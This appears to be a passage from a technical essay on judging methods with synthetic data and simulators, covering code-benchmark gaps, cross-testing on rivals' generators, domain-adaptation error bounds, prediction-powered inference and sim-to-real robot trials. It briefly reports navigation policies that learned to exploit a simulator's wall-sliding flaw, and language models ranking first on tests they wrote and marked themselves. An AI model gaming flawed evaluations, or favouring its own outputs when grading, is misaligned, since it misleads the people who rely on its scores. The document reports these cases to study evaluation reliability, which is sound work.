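The lack of surrounding code may help explain the gap between scores on ClassEval and on real classes. The models saw only an outline of each class, whereas a programmer would see the rest of the project. The errors suggest that this mattered. On ClassEval, 72% of failures were wrong results, while on the real classes almost half came from trying to use a property or function that an object did not have, which is an easy mistake to make without seeing where the object is defined. ClassEval scores don't predict scores on isolated real classes, but a model with access to the whole project might do much better.

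The models' rankings on ClassEval are doubtful too. All seven models scored within 5 points of one another there, but on the older real classes their scores fell by between 52 points (Codestral) and 62 points (GPT-OSS). Differences in the size of the drop could easily reverse a lead of a few points.

### Testing each candidate on its rivals' data

A developer with no real data can still test whether a ranking depends on the choice of generator. The developer runs every candidate on data from each candidate's matched generator, then checks whether the winner changes.

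In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) tested published methods on each other's evaluation designs. They chose two methods for finding subtypes of cancer and two for finding genes that are more active in one group of samples than another. They repeated each method's original evaluation, then tested it with the datasets, competing methods and measures of success from the evaluation of the other method for the same task. Three of the four methods did worse on the other method's design, mainly because the datasets were different. The cancer studies had used real data, so the same problem can arise when researchers select real datasets that happen to suit their method. The study covered only four papers because most of the others considered did not provide working code for their results.

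The simplest trading rules are an example of how to read such a test. The table repeats their annual Sharpe ratios, before costs, from the section on trading rules.

| Generator | Trend-following rule | Mean-reversion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trending prices, $\phi=+0.1$ | +1.27 | −1.27 |
| Reverting prices, $\phi=-0.1$ | −1.27 | +1.27 |

Each rule beats the other by the same margin on data from the generator that matches its assumptions. A trader who saw only the first row would choose trend-following, but the full table gives no reason to prefer either rule.

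The results on a rival's generator are usually the informative ones, because a method that is the best possible for its own generator is certain to win there. Sometimes a method loses more on a rival's generator than it gains on its own. In the first section's example of noisy measurements, halving each measurement reduced the average loss by 0.5 when the generator's assumptions held, but raised it by 1.5 when the true quantities were near 3. If these are the only two possibilities, halving is worthwhile only for someone who is more than 75% sure that the assumptions hold.

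The translation tests by Xu and colleagues, in which each model came first on the test it had written and marked, have the same structure. But they used three models, Gemini, GPT and Claude, so each pair can also be compared on a test written and marked by the third model, which is not part of the comparison. Claude's test put Gemini ahead of GPT, Gemini's put GPT ahead of Claude, and GPT's put Gemini ahead of Claude. These results consistently rank Gemini first, GPT second and Claude third, although the first two differences were very small.

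Their results also show that a neutral party should mark the tests. The models' advantage on their own tests averaged 0.26 to 0.55 places in the ranking when the models marked the translations themselves, but only 0.09 to 0.24 when a separate program did. Tests by different models also vary in difficulty, so *Silencer* measures each model's score relative to a group of reference models before comparing tests.

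A weaker version of cross-testing uses several copies of one generator. In *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023) trained a neural network to imitate the records of prostate cancer patients. They trained seven kinds of prediction model on its output and ranked them by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. On real records, logistic regression was best with 0.869 and a deep neural network was worst with 0.767. On further data from the same generator, logistic regression scored 0.866 and fell to fourth place, while the deep network scored 0.849 and rose to fifth. The more flexible models had learned the generator's errors, which raised their scores on data containing the same errors.

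They then retrained the generator from different random starting points and tested each prediction model on data from copies other than the one it had learned from. With as few as five copies, the average scores ranked all seven models in the same order as the real records did. The scores varied considerably between runs, so the perfect match may be partly luck. The copies also had the same design and learned from the same patients, and van Breugel and colleagues note that the method needs further research for cases where every copy makes the same error.

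Cross-testing with different generators has a similar limit. It can show that a ranking depends on the generator, but not which generator is closest to the real data. A candidate that wins on every generator may still lose on real data that resemble none of them. For example, the generators matched to two trend-following rules would both contain trends, so the test would never include prices that tend to reverse.

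All the generators may also leave out the same thing. For example, neither generator in the trading table includes trading costs. With daily volatility of 1%, a cost of about 0.08% on each purchase or sale would cancel the winning rule's gain in both rows, and comparing the rows would not reveal the omission.

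## Bounding the error on real data

Comparing a method's scores on synthetic and real data requires real cases with known right answers, and a developer may have few or none. Theorists have therefore looked for guaranteed limits on how much a score can change between the two, given the distance between their distributions.

The simplest guarantee uses the total variation distance. Take a loss $\ell$ between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the probabilities of case $x$, including its right answer, in real and synthetic data. Then

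$$E_{\text{real}}[\ell]-E_{\text{syn}}[\ell]=\sum_x \ell(x)\,[p(x)-q(x)]\;\le\sum_{x:\,p(x)>q(x)}[p(x)-q(x)]$$

because the sum is largest when the loss is 1 wherever real data are more likely and 0 everywhere else. The right-hand side is the total variation distance. Swapping the two distributions gives the same limit in the other direction, so the real and synthetic errors differ by at most this distance.

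The guarantee is usually too weak to help. With a distance of 0.8, a method that is 95% accurate on synthetic data might be only 15% accurate on real data, which is worse than guessing yes-or-no answers by coin toss. Distances this large are common, since the distance is at least 0.8 whenever a classifier can tell real items from synthetic ones 90% of the time. The guarantee needs a maximum for the distance, though, and a classifier gives only a minimum. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) point out that no finite sample gives an accurate estimate of the distance for arbitrary distributions.

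A small distance guarantees a small change in a bounded loss, but that change can still reverse a decision, as it does with the choice of trading rule for the trending and reverting one-day generators.

Profits have no such limit, because a single day can cost any amount. Suppose a crash costs the trend-following rule half its money on one real day in 500, and the generator leaves crashes out. The distance for a single day is then only 0.002, but the crashes cost the rule 0.1% a day on average, more than the 0.08% a day it earns when $\phi$ is 0.1.

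### Small daily differences over a long price path

Differences that are tiny on any one day add up over a long series. For two successive returns, the total variation distance between the one-day generator with $\phi=0.1$ and independent returns with the same variance is about 0.03.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence shows how the difference grows. It is the average logarithm of how many times more probable the data are under the generator that produced them than under the other one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Each new day adds

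$$-\tfrac12\ln(1-\phi^2)\approx\tfrac12\phi^2=0.005\ \text{nats}$$

Over ten years (2,520 trading days), the divergence reaches about 12.7 nats, so the odds typically favour the right generator by about 300,000 to 1.

Pinsker's inequality, the standard way to turn a divergence $D$ into a limit on the total variation distance, is

$$\text{total variation}\le\sqrt{D/2}$$

The limit is 0.05 after one day, passes 1 after about 19 months and reaches 2.5 after ten years. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the limit is uninformative once it passes 1. A sharper inequality would hardly help at ten years, because the actual distance by then is about 0.99.

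How much this matters depends on what the tester measures. The share of days on which the rule picks the right direction depends only on pairs of returns, so it differs by about 3 percentage points between the two generators, regardless of how long the series is. Whether the rule loses money over the ten years depends on the full path. Before costs, it loses money half the time with independent returns and almost never with the trend.

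### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Total variation treats a price of 100.13 as no closer to 100.10 than to 5. The Wasserstein distance accounts for closeness. It is the smallest average distance the synthetic items would have to move to match the real ones. If moving an item by one unit changes the loss by at most $K$, the average losses on the synthetic and real data differ by at most $K$ times the Wasserstein distance.

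This solves the problem of the simulator that rounds prices to one decimal place. The total variation distance between its data and the real data was at least 0.9, but rounding moves a price by only 0.025 on average. If the loss changes by at most 0.1 per unit of price, the average losses on real and synthetic data differ by at most 0.0025.

The guarantee requires a smooth loss, but many losses are discontinuous. An image classifier's error, for example, jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between two classes. Odunlami and colleagues prove that if a class of models is flexible enough, some model in it can be nearly perfect on synthetic data and nearly always wrong on real data, even when the Wasserstein distance between the two is arbitrarily small. Their classifier trained on mislabelled photographs is a practical example.

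The model's error on real data can be bounded if its score for a class and the true log-odds of that class both have a maximum slope. Around each synthetic item that the model classifies correctly, there is then a radius within which neither can change sign, so the model is also correct on any real item inside it. The model's error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at most the share of real items outside every such radius. To calculate the radius, though, a developer has to know how quickly the true log-odds change, and cannot learn this from synthetic data.

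Coverage can also bound the real error. If no kind of case is more than three times as common in real data as in synthetic data, and the right answers are the same in both, the real error is at most three times the synthetic error. A synthetic error of 5% guarantees a real error of at most 15%, even though the total variation distance could be as high as two thirds. The bound fails if the generator never produces a kind of case that occurs in real data. Odunlami and colleagues conclude that this condition can hardly be checked in realistic settings.

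### A bound for one class of models

Ben-David and colleagues instead count a difference between the distributions only if it could affect the models under consideration. They assume yes-or-no answers and a fixed class of models, such as all rules of the form "yes if the price is below $t$". Let $D$ be the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between the share of real cases and the share of synthetic cases on which the two models disagree.

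Let $h$ be the model under test, with errors $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}(h)$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{syn}}(h)$, and let $h^*$ be the model in the class with the smallest sum of real and synthetic errors. Call that sum $\lambda$. Wherever $h$ is wrong, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two models disagree, so

$$\varepsilon_{\text{real}}(h)\le\varepsilon_{\text{real}}(h^*)+P_{\text{real}}(h\ne h^*)$$

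By the definition of $D$, the two models disagree on real data at most $D$ more often than on synthetic data. On synthetic data, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens with a probability of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{syn}}(h)+\varepsilon_{\text{syn}}(h^*)$. Combining these steps gives

$$\varepsilon_{\text{real}}(h)\le\varepsilon_{\text{syn}}(h)+D+\lambda$$

$D$ is tiny for the rounded prices. Two threshold rules disagree on an interval of prices, and if real prices are spread evenly from 50 to 150, rounding changes the share of prices in any interval by less than 0.001.

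Unlike total variation, $D$ can be estimated from unlabelled data if the class of models is simple enough. The usual measure of a class's flexibility is its VC dimension $d$, the largest number of items that its models can label in every possible way. With $m$ items of each kind, the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$ after adding a margin of

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

to the estimated $D$. Threshold rules have $d=1$, so 10,000 items of each kind give a margin of 0.19 at 95% confidence. For a class with $d=1{,}000$, which is small by the standards of neural networks, the margin is still 0.68 with a million items of each kind.

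More data would shrink this margin, but no amount of unlabelled data is enough to estimate $\lambda$, because $\lambda$ includes a model's error on real cases. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists dozens of later bounds of this type. Most of them, including all those that use the Wasserstein distance, still contain a term that can't be estimated without real labels.

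### Why the missing term cannot be avoided

A small example shows what can go wrong when $\lambda$ is unknown. Suppose 50 synthetic points lie at 0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99, all with the right answer "no", and 50 real points lie at 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 1.00, all with the right answer "yes". Each real point is only 0.01 from a synthetic one, and the shares of the two sets that fall in any interval differ by at most 0.02. A rule of the form "yes if below $t$" is perfect on the synthetic points only if $t$ is 0.01 or less, and then it is wrong on every real point. Here $\lambda$ is 1, so the bound correctly gives no assurance, but the points' positions alone would not reveal the problem.

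This is a variation on an example from Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. They consider three assumptions that might justify trusting a model trained on one distribution and used on another:

- The inputs have similar distributions, in the sense that $D$ is small.
- Some model in the class does well on both, so $\lambda$ is small.
- Identical inputs have the same right answer in both.

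The third assumption adds little, although it sounds strong. In the example, it holds trivially because no input occurs in both sets. Ben-David and colleagues prove that it is not enough when combined with only one of the other two assumptions. For any learning method without real labels, and any number of samples, there are then cases in which the method's error on real data is at least one half with a probability of at least one half.

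Adjusting the synthetic data doesn't avoid the problem either. A popular remedy gives more weight to synthetic items that resemble real ones. Ben-David and colleagues describe pairs of problems that look identical in all the available data, yet this weighting greatly improves the result in one and ruins it in the other. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, add that even under very strong assumptions, the number of samples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

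These theorems are about learning a model, but the same obstacle arises in estimating the accuracy of a finished one. According to *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), unlabelled real data determine a model's accuracy only if further assumptions rule out all but one possible relation between inputs and correct answers.

Suppose a program diagnoses an illness whenever a patient coughs. In the synthetic data, half the patients are ill, and 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones cough, so the program is right 80% of the time. Among real patients, 84% cough. If patients who cough and patients who don't are each as likely to be ill as before, the program is now right 77% of the time. If instead ill and healthy patients each cough as often as before, then 90% of the real patients must be ill, and the program is right 88% of the time. Observing more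 real patients can't show which figure is correct unless we know which of them are ill.

### A few real trials and many simulated ones

Running a modest number of real trials avoids all of these assumptions. With 100 real trials and a success rate near 60%, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points, however much the real and synthetic distributions differ. A simulator is then useful only for making that estimate more precise.

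*Prediction-powered inference* is a method for doing this. Statisticians developed it to combine a few accurate measurements with many predictions, for example a few galaxies classified by people with a much larger number classified by a program. To apply it here, a tester runs $n$ trials both in reality and in simulation, under matching conditions, and $N$ more in simulation only. Let $Y$ be a real outcome and $F$ the matching simulated one, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The estimate of the real success rate is

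$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}F_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-F_i)$$

The first average is the estimate from simulation alone, and the second corrects its bias. For example, a robot might succeed in 70% of 10,000 simulated trials. If the simulated robot succeeds 72 times in the 100 paired trials and the real one succeeds 63 times, the corrected estimate is 70% minus 9 percentage points, or 61%.

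If all the trials come from the same range of conditions, the average of $\hat\theta$ over many repetitions is $E[F]+E[Y]-E[F]=E[Y]$. The estimate is therefore unbiased however wrong the simulator is. The two averages come from separate trials, so their variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\sigma_F^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_F^2-2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_F}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_F$ are the standard deviations of the real and simulated outcomes, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them in paired trials. The estimate from real trials alone has variance $\sigma_Y^2/n$. With plenty of simulated trials, the combined estimate has lower variance only if $\rho$ exceeds $\sigma_F/(2\sigma_Y)$.

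Take true success rates of 60% in reality and 70% in simulation, which give $\sigma_Y^2=0.24$ and $\sigma_F^2=0.21$, with 100 paired trials and 10,000 simulated ones. A correlation of 0.7 means that the real and simulated outcomes agree in about 85% of pairs. The variance is then

$$\frac{0.21}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.24+0.21-0.314}{100}\approx0.00138$$

and the standard error is 3.7 points instead of 4.9. With a correlation of 0.3, where the outcomes agree in about 67% of pairs, it rises to 5.6 points, which is worse than ignoring the simulator. The break-even correlation is about 0.47.

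*PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight $w$ that controls how much the simulator counts:

$$\hat\theta_w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i+w\Big(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}F_j-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i\Big)$$

A weight of 0 ignores the simulator, and a weight of 1 gives the original estimate. Any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, because the bracket averages zero. Minimizing the variance gives

$$w^*=\rho\,\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_F}\cdot\frac{N}{n+N},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_{w^*})=\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\Big(1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}\Big)$$

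The table gives standard errors in percentage points for the same example. The last column gives the number of real trials needed to match the precision of the tuned estimate.

| Correlation | Real trials alone | Untuned | Tuned | Equivalent real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 110 |
| 0.7 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 194 |

So 10,000 simulated trials with a correlation of 0.7 are worth 94 real ones, and an unlimited number would be worth only 96. For large $N$, the number of real trials needed for a given precision is multiplied by about $1-\rho^2$. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives the same result and extends the calculation to comparisons between two groups. A tester choosing between two robots can likewise run both under the same conditions and apply the method to the difference in their outcomes. This estimates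 the real difference directly instead of assuming that the simulated ranking holds.

The table assumes the best weight is known, but in practice the tester has to estimate it from the same few trials, and a bad estimate can make the result worse. *No Free Lunch* (2025) calculates when the tuned version beats real data alone. For normally distributed data, the correlation has to be at least $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.10 with 100 real trials and 0.24 with 20. Tuning therefore removes most of the risk of using a poor simulator, but some risk remains when there are very few real trials.

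Even a perfect simulator can have a low correlation with reality. Suppose a robot has a 60% chance of success under all conditions, and the simulator reproduces that chance exactly. The real and simulated outcomes are random and independent of each other, so their correlation is zero and the simulated trials don't improve the estimate, even though their average is right. The tester gives up the information in that average to get an estimate that doesn't rely on the simulator being right.

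### How well simulation predicts robots' performance

These methods suit robotics because real trials are slow. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested nine navigation models on a small wheeled robot in a room with cardboard obstacles, and in a 3D scan of the same room in the Habitat simulator. They used three obstacle layouts, with five routes in each and three attempts per route. The real trials took 40.5 hours, while the simulated ones took under a minute.

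With the settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation between the nine models' simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all models succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. Much of the difference came from a flaw in the simulator. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it instead of stopping, and some models had learned to use this to take shortcuts. The real robot stops when it touches a wall, so these shortcuts improved success rates only in simulation.

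Kadian and colleagues then switched sliding off and tried eleven levels of noise in the robot's movements. The best combination raised the correlation for success rates from 0.18 to 0.844. For a second measure, which also rewards short routes, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of model pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from nine to five out of 36.

Kadian and colleagues chose the settings using the same real trials they used to measure the improvement, so 0.844 is probably too high. It also comes from only nine models, so even if they had chosen the settings on other trials, a 95% interval would run from about 0.4 to 0.97. The sliding is a physical error with a clear explanation, so removing it should help elsewhere too. The choice of noise level is less convincing, because the best level was zero and real robots never move exactly as instructed. Kadian and colleagues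 suspect their noise model was wrong.

Recent simulators have reached higher correlations on some tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares its simulated results for picking up objects with 752 real trials from a shared testing project, and reports a correlation of 0.96 across policies (programs that control a robot) and a rank correlation of 0.98. It had fewer real trials for opening and closing things, and those correlations were positive but much less certain. *X2Real* (2026) compares one policy's real and simulated success rates on different tasks. The correlation was 0.96 for general manipulation but 0.74 for all tasks together. When placing a spoon in a bowl, the policy succeeded 100% of the time in reality and 80% in simulation, but it did so "in different ways".

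A high correlation can hide a constant bias. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) uses a learned video model as its simulator and finds that the simulator makes tasks easier than they really are, even though its results correlate better with real results than an earlier model's did. The comparison involves only three policies with five real trials per task, and three points can easily line up by chance. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that the ordinary correlation becomes unstable when policies have similar real success rates. It recommends also measuring how often the simulator ranks policies wrongly and how large the real difference between those policies was each time.

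### Combining real and simulated robot trials

These correlations compare averages for whole policies or tasks. The gain from prediction-powered inference depends instead on whether the simulator predicts how one policy's results vary across conditions, which is much harder.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measured that correlation and applied the untuned estimate to a robot arm. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They tested two policies. The first had learned to put a tomato on a plate from 200 demonstrations, and they tested how well it could do the same with other objects. The second was $\pi_0$, a general-purpose robot model, which they had trained further on seven objects. Trials could earn partial credit, such as half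 marks for grasping an object without placing it.

For each real starting position, they averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions to reduce the effect of luck. They then calculated 90% confidence intervals from 60 paired trials and up to 2,100 additional simulated trials.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, five positions | 0.72 | Over 25% |
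| $\pi_0$, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| $\pi_0$, the three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

For the tomato policy, 700 additional simulated trials narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. With this correlation, the variance formula for the tuned estimate would give a saving of about 48%. The actual saving was smaller partly because Badithela and colleagues did not tune the weight, and partly because they used intervals whose error rate is guaranteed even in small samples, which are wider than the usual approximate intervals. In a separate test that used one simulator in place of reality, a rival method that tunes the weight using the data sometimes gave intervals that contained the true value less often than they should have.

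The two results for $\pi_0$ differ only in whether they include the fourth starting position. The simulator correctly predicted that this position would be harder than the other three, but within those three it could not predict which objects would be difficult. Reporting only the correlation of 0.59 would therefore overstate what the simulator can predict.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to delicate manipulation tasks, using the same estimate with simulated scenes built from images of real scenes. *X4Val* (2026) removes the need for exact pairs. It trains a model on the few real results to predict outcomes from other data, such as trials of an earlier version of the policy or in another place. These predictions replace the paired simulations. In its case studies, this gave narrower intervals than real trials alone.

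### Real trials have to match the conditions of use

The correction removes the simulator's bias only for conditions like those in the real trials. If a company tests a robot on 100 clean, well-lit tables and sells it to restaurants, the estimate applies only to clean, well-lit tables. Running more simulations makes the estimate more precise but doesn't make it apply to restaurants with different conditions.

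The additional simulated trials must also cover the same range of conditions as the paired ones. Otherwise the simulator's averages in the two parts of the estimate no longer cancel. If the additional objects are easier and raise the simulated success rate by 5 points, the untuned estimate of the real rate is also 5 points too high, however many trials the tester runs.

Badithela and colleagues could not fully meet this condition. Their method requires one large collection of real objects with matching 3D models, from which the tester randomly picks some for real trials. No such collection exists, so they took the additional objects from a public library of 3D models, after removing those unlike anything in their real set of toy kitchen items. Their guarantee therefore depends on the library's objects being about as difficult as the toy items, and on the toy items being typical of what the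 robot will eventually handle.

Testers in other fields may find the condition even harder to meet. When real people play customers from written instructions, they act on made-up wishes. A trader's real trials all come from past prices, so no correction based on them can account for any later change in the market.
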